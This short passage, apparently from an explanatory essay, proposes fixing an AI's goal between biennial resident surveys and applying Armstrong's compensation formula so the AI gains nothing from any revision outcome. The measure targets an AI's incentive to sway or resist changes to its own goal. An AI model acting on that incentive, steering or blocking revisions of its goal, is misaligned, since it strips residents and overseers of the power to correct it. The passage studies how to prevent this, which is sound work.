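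Designers could combine the two approaches by fixing the target for a set period and then letting people revise it. A town might have an outside body survey residents every two years and keep the AI's goal unchanged in between. Armstrong's compensation formula could apply at each revision, so that the AI wouldn't gain more from one result than another. The AI would also have no reason to protect what residents might come to want, so the council would have to protect the old trees itself until the next survey.
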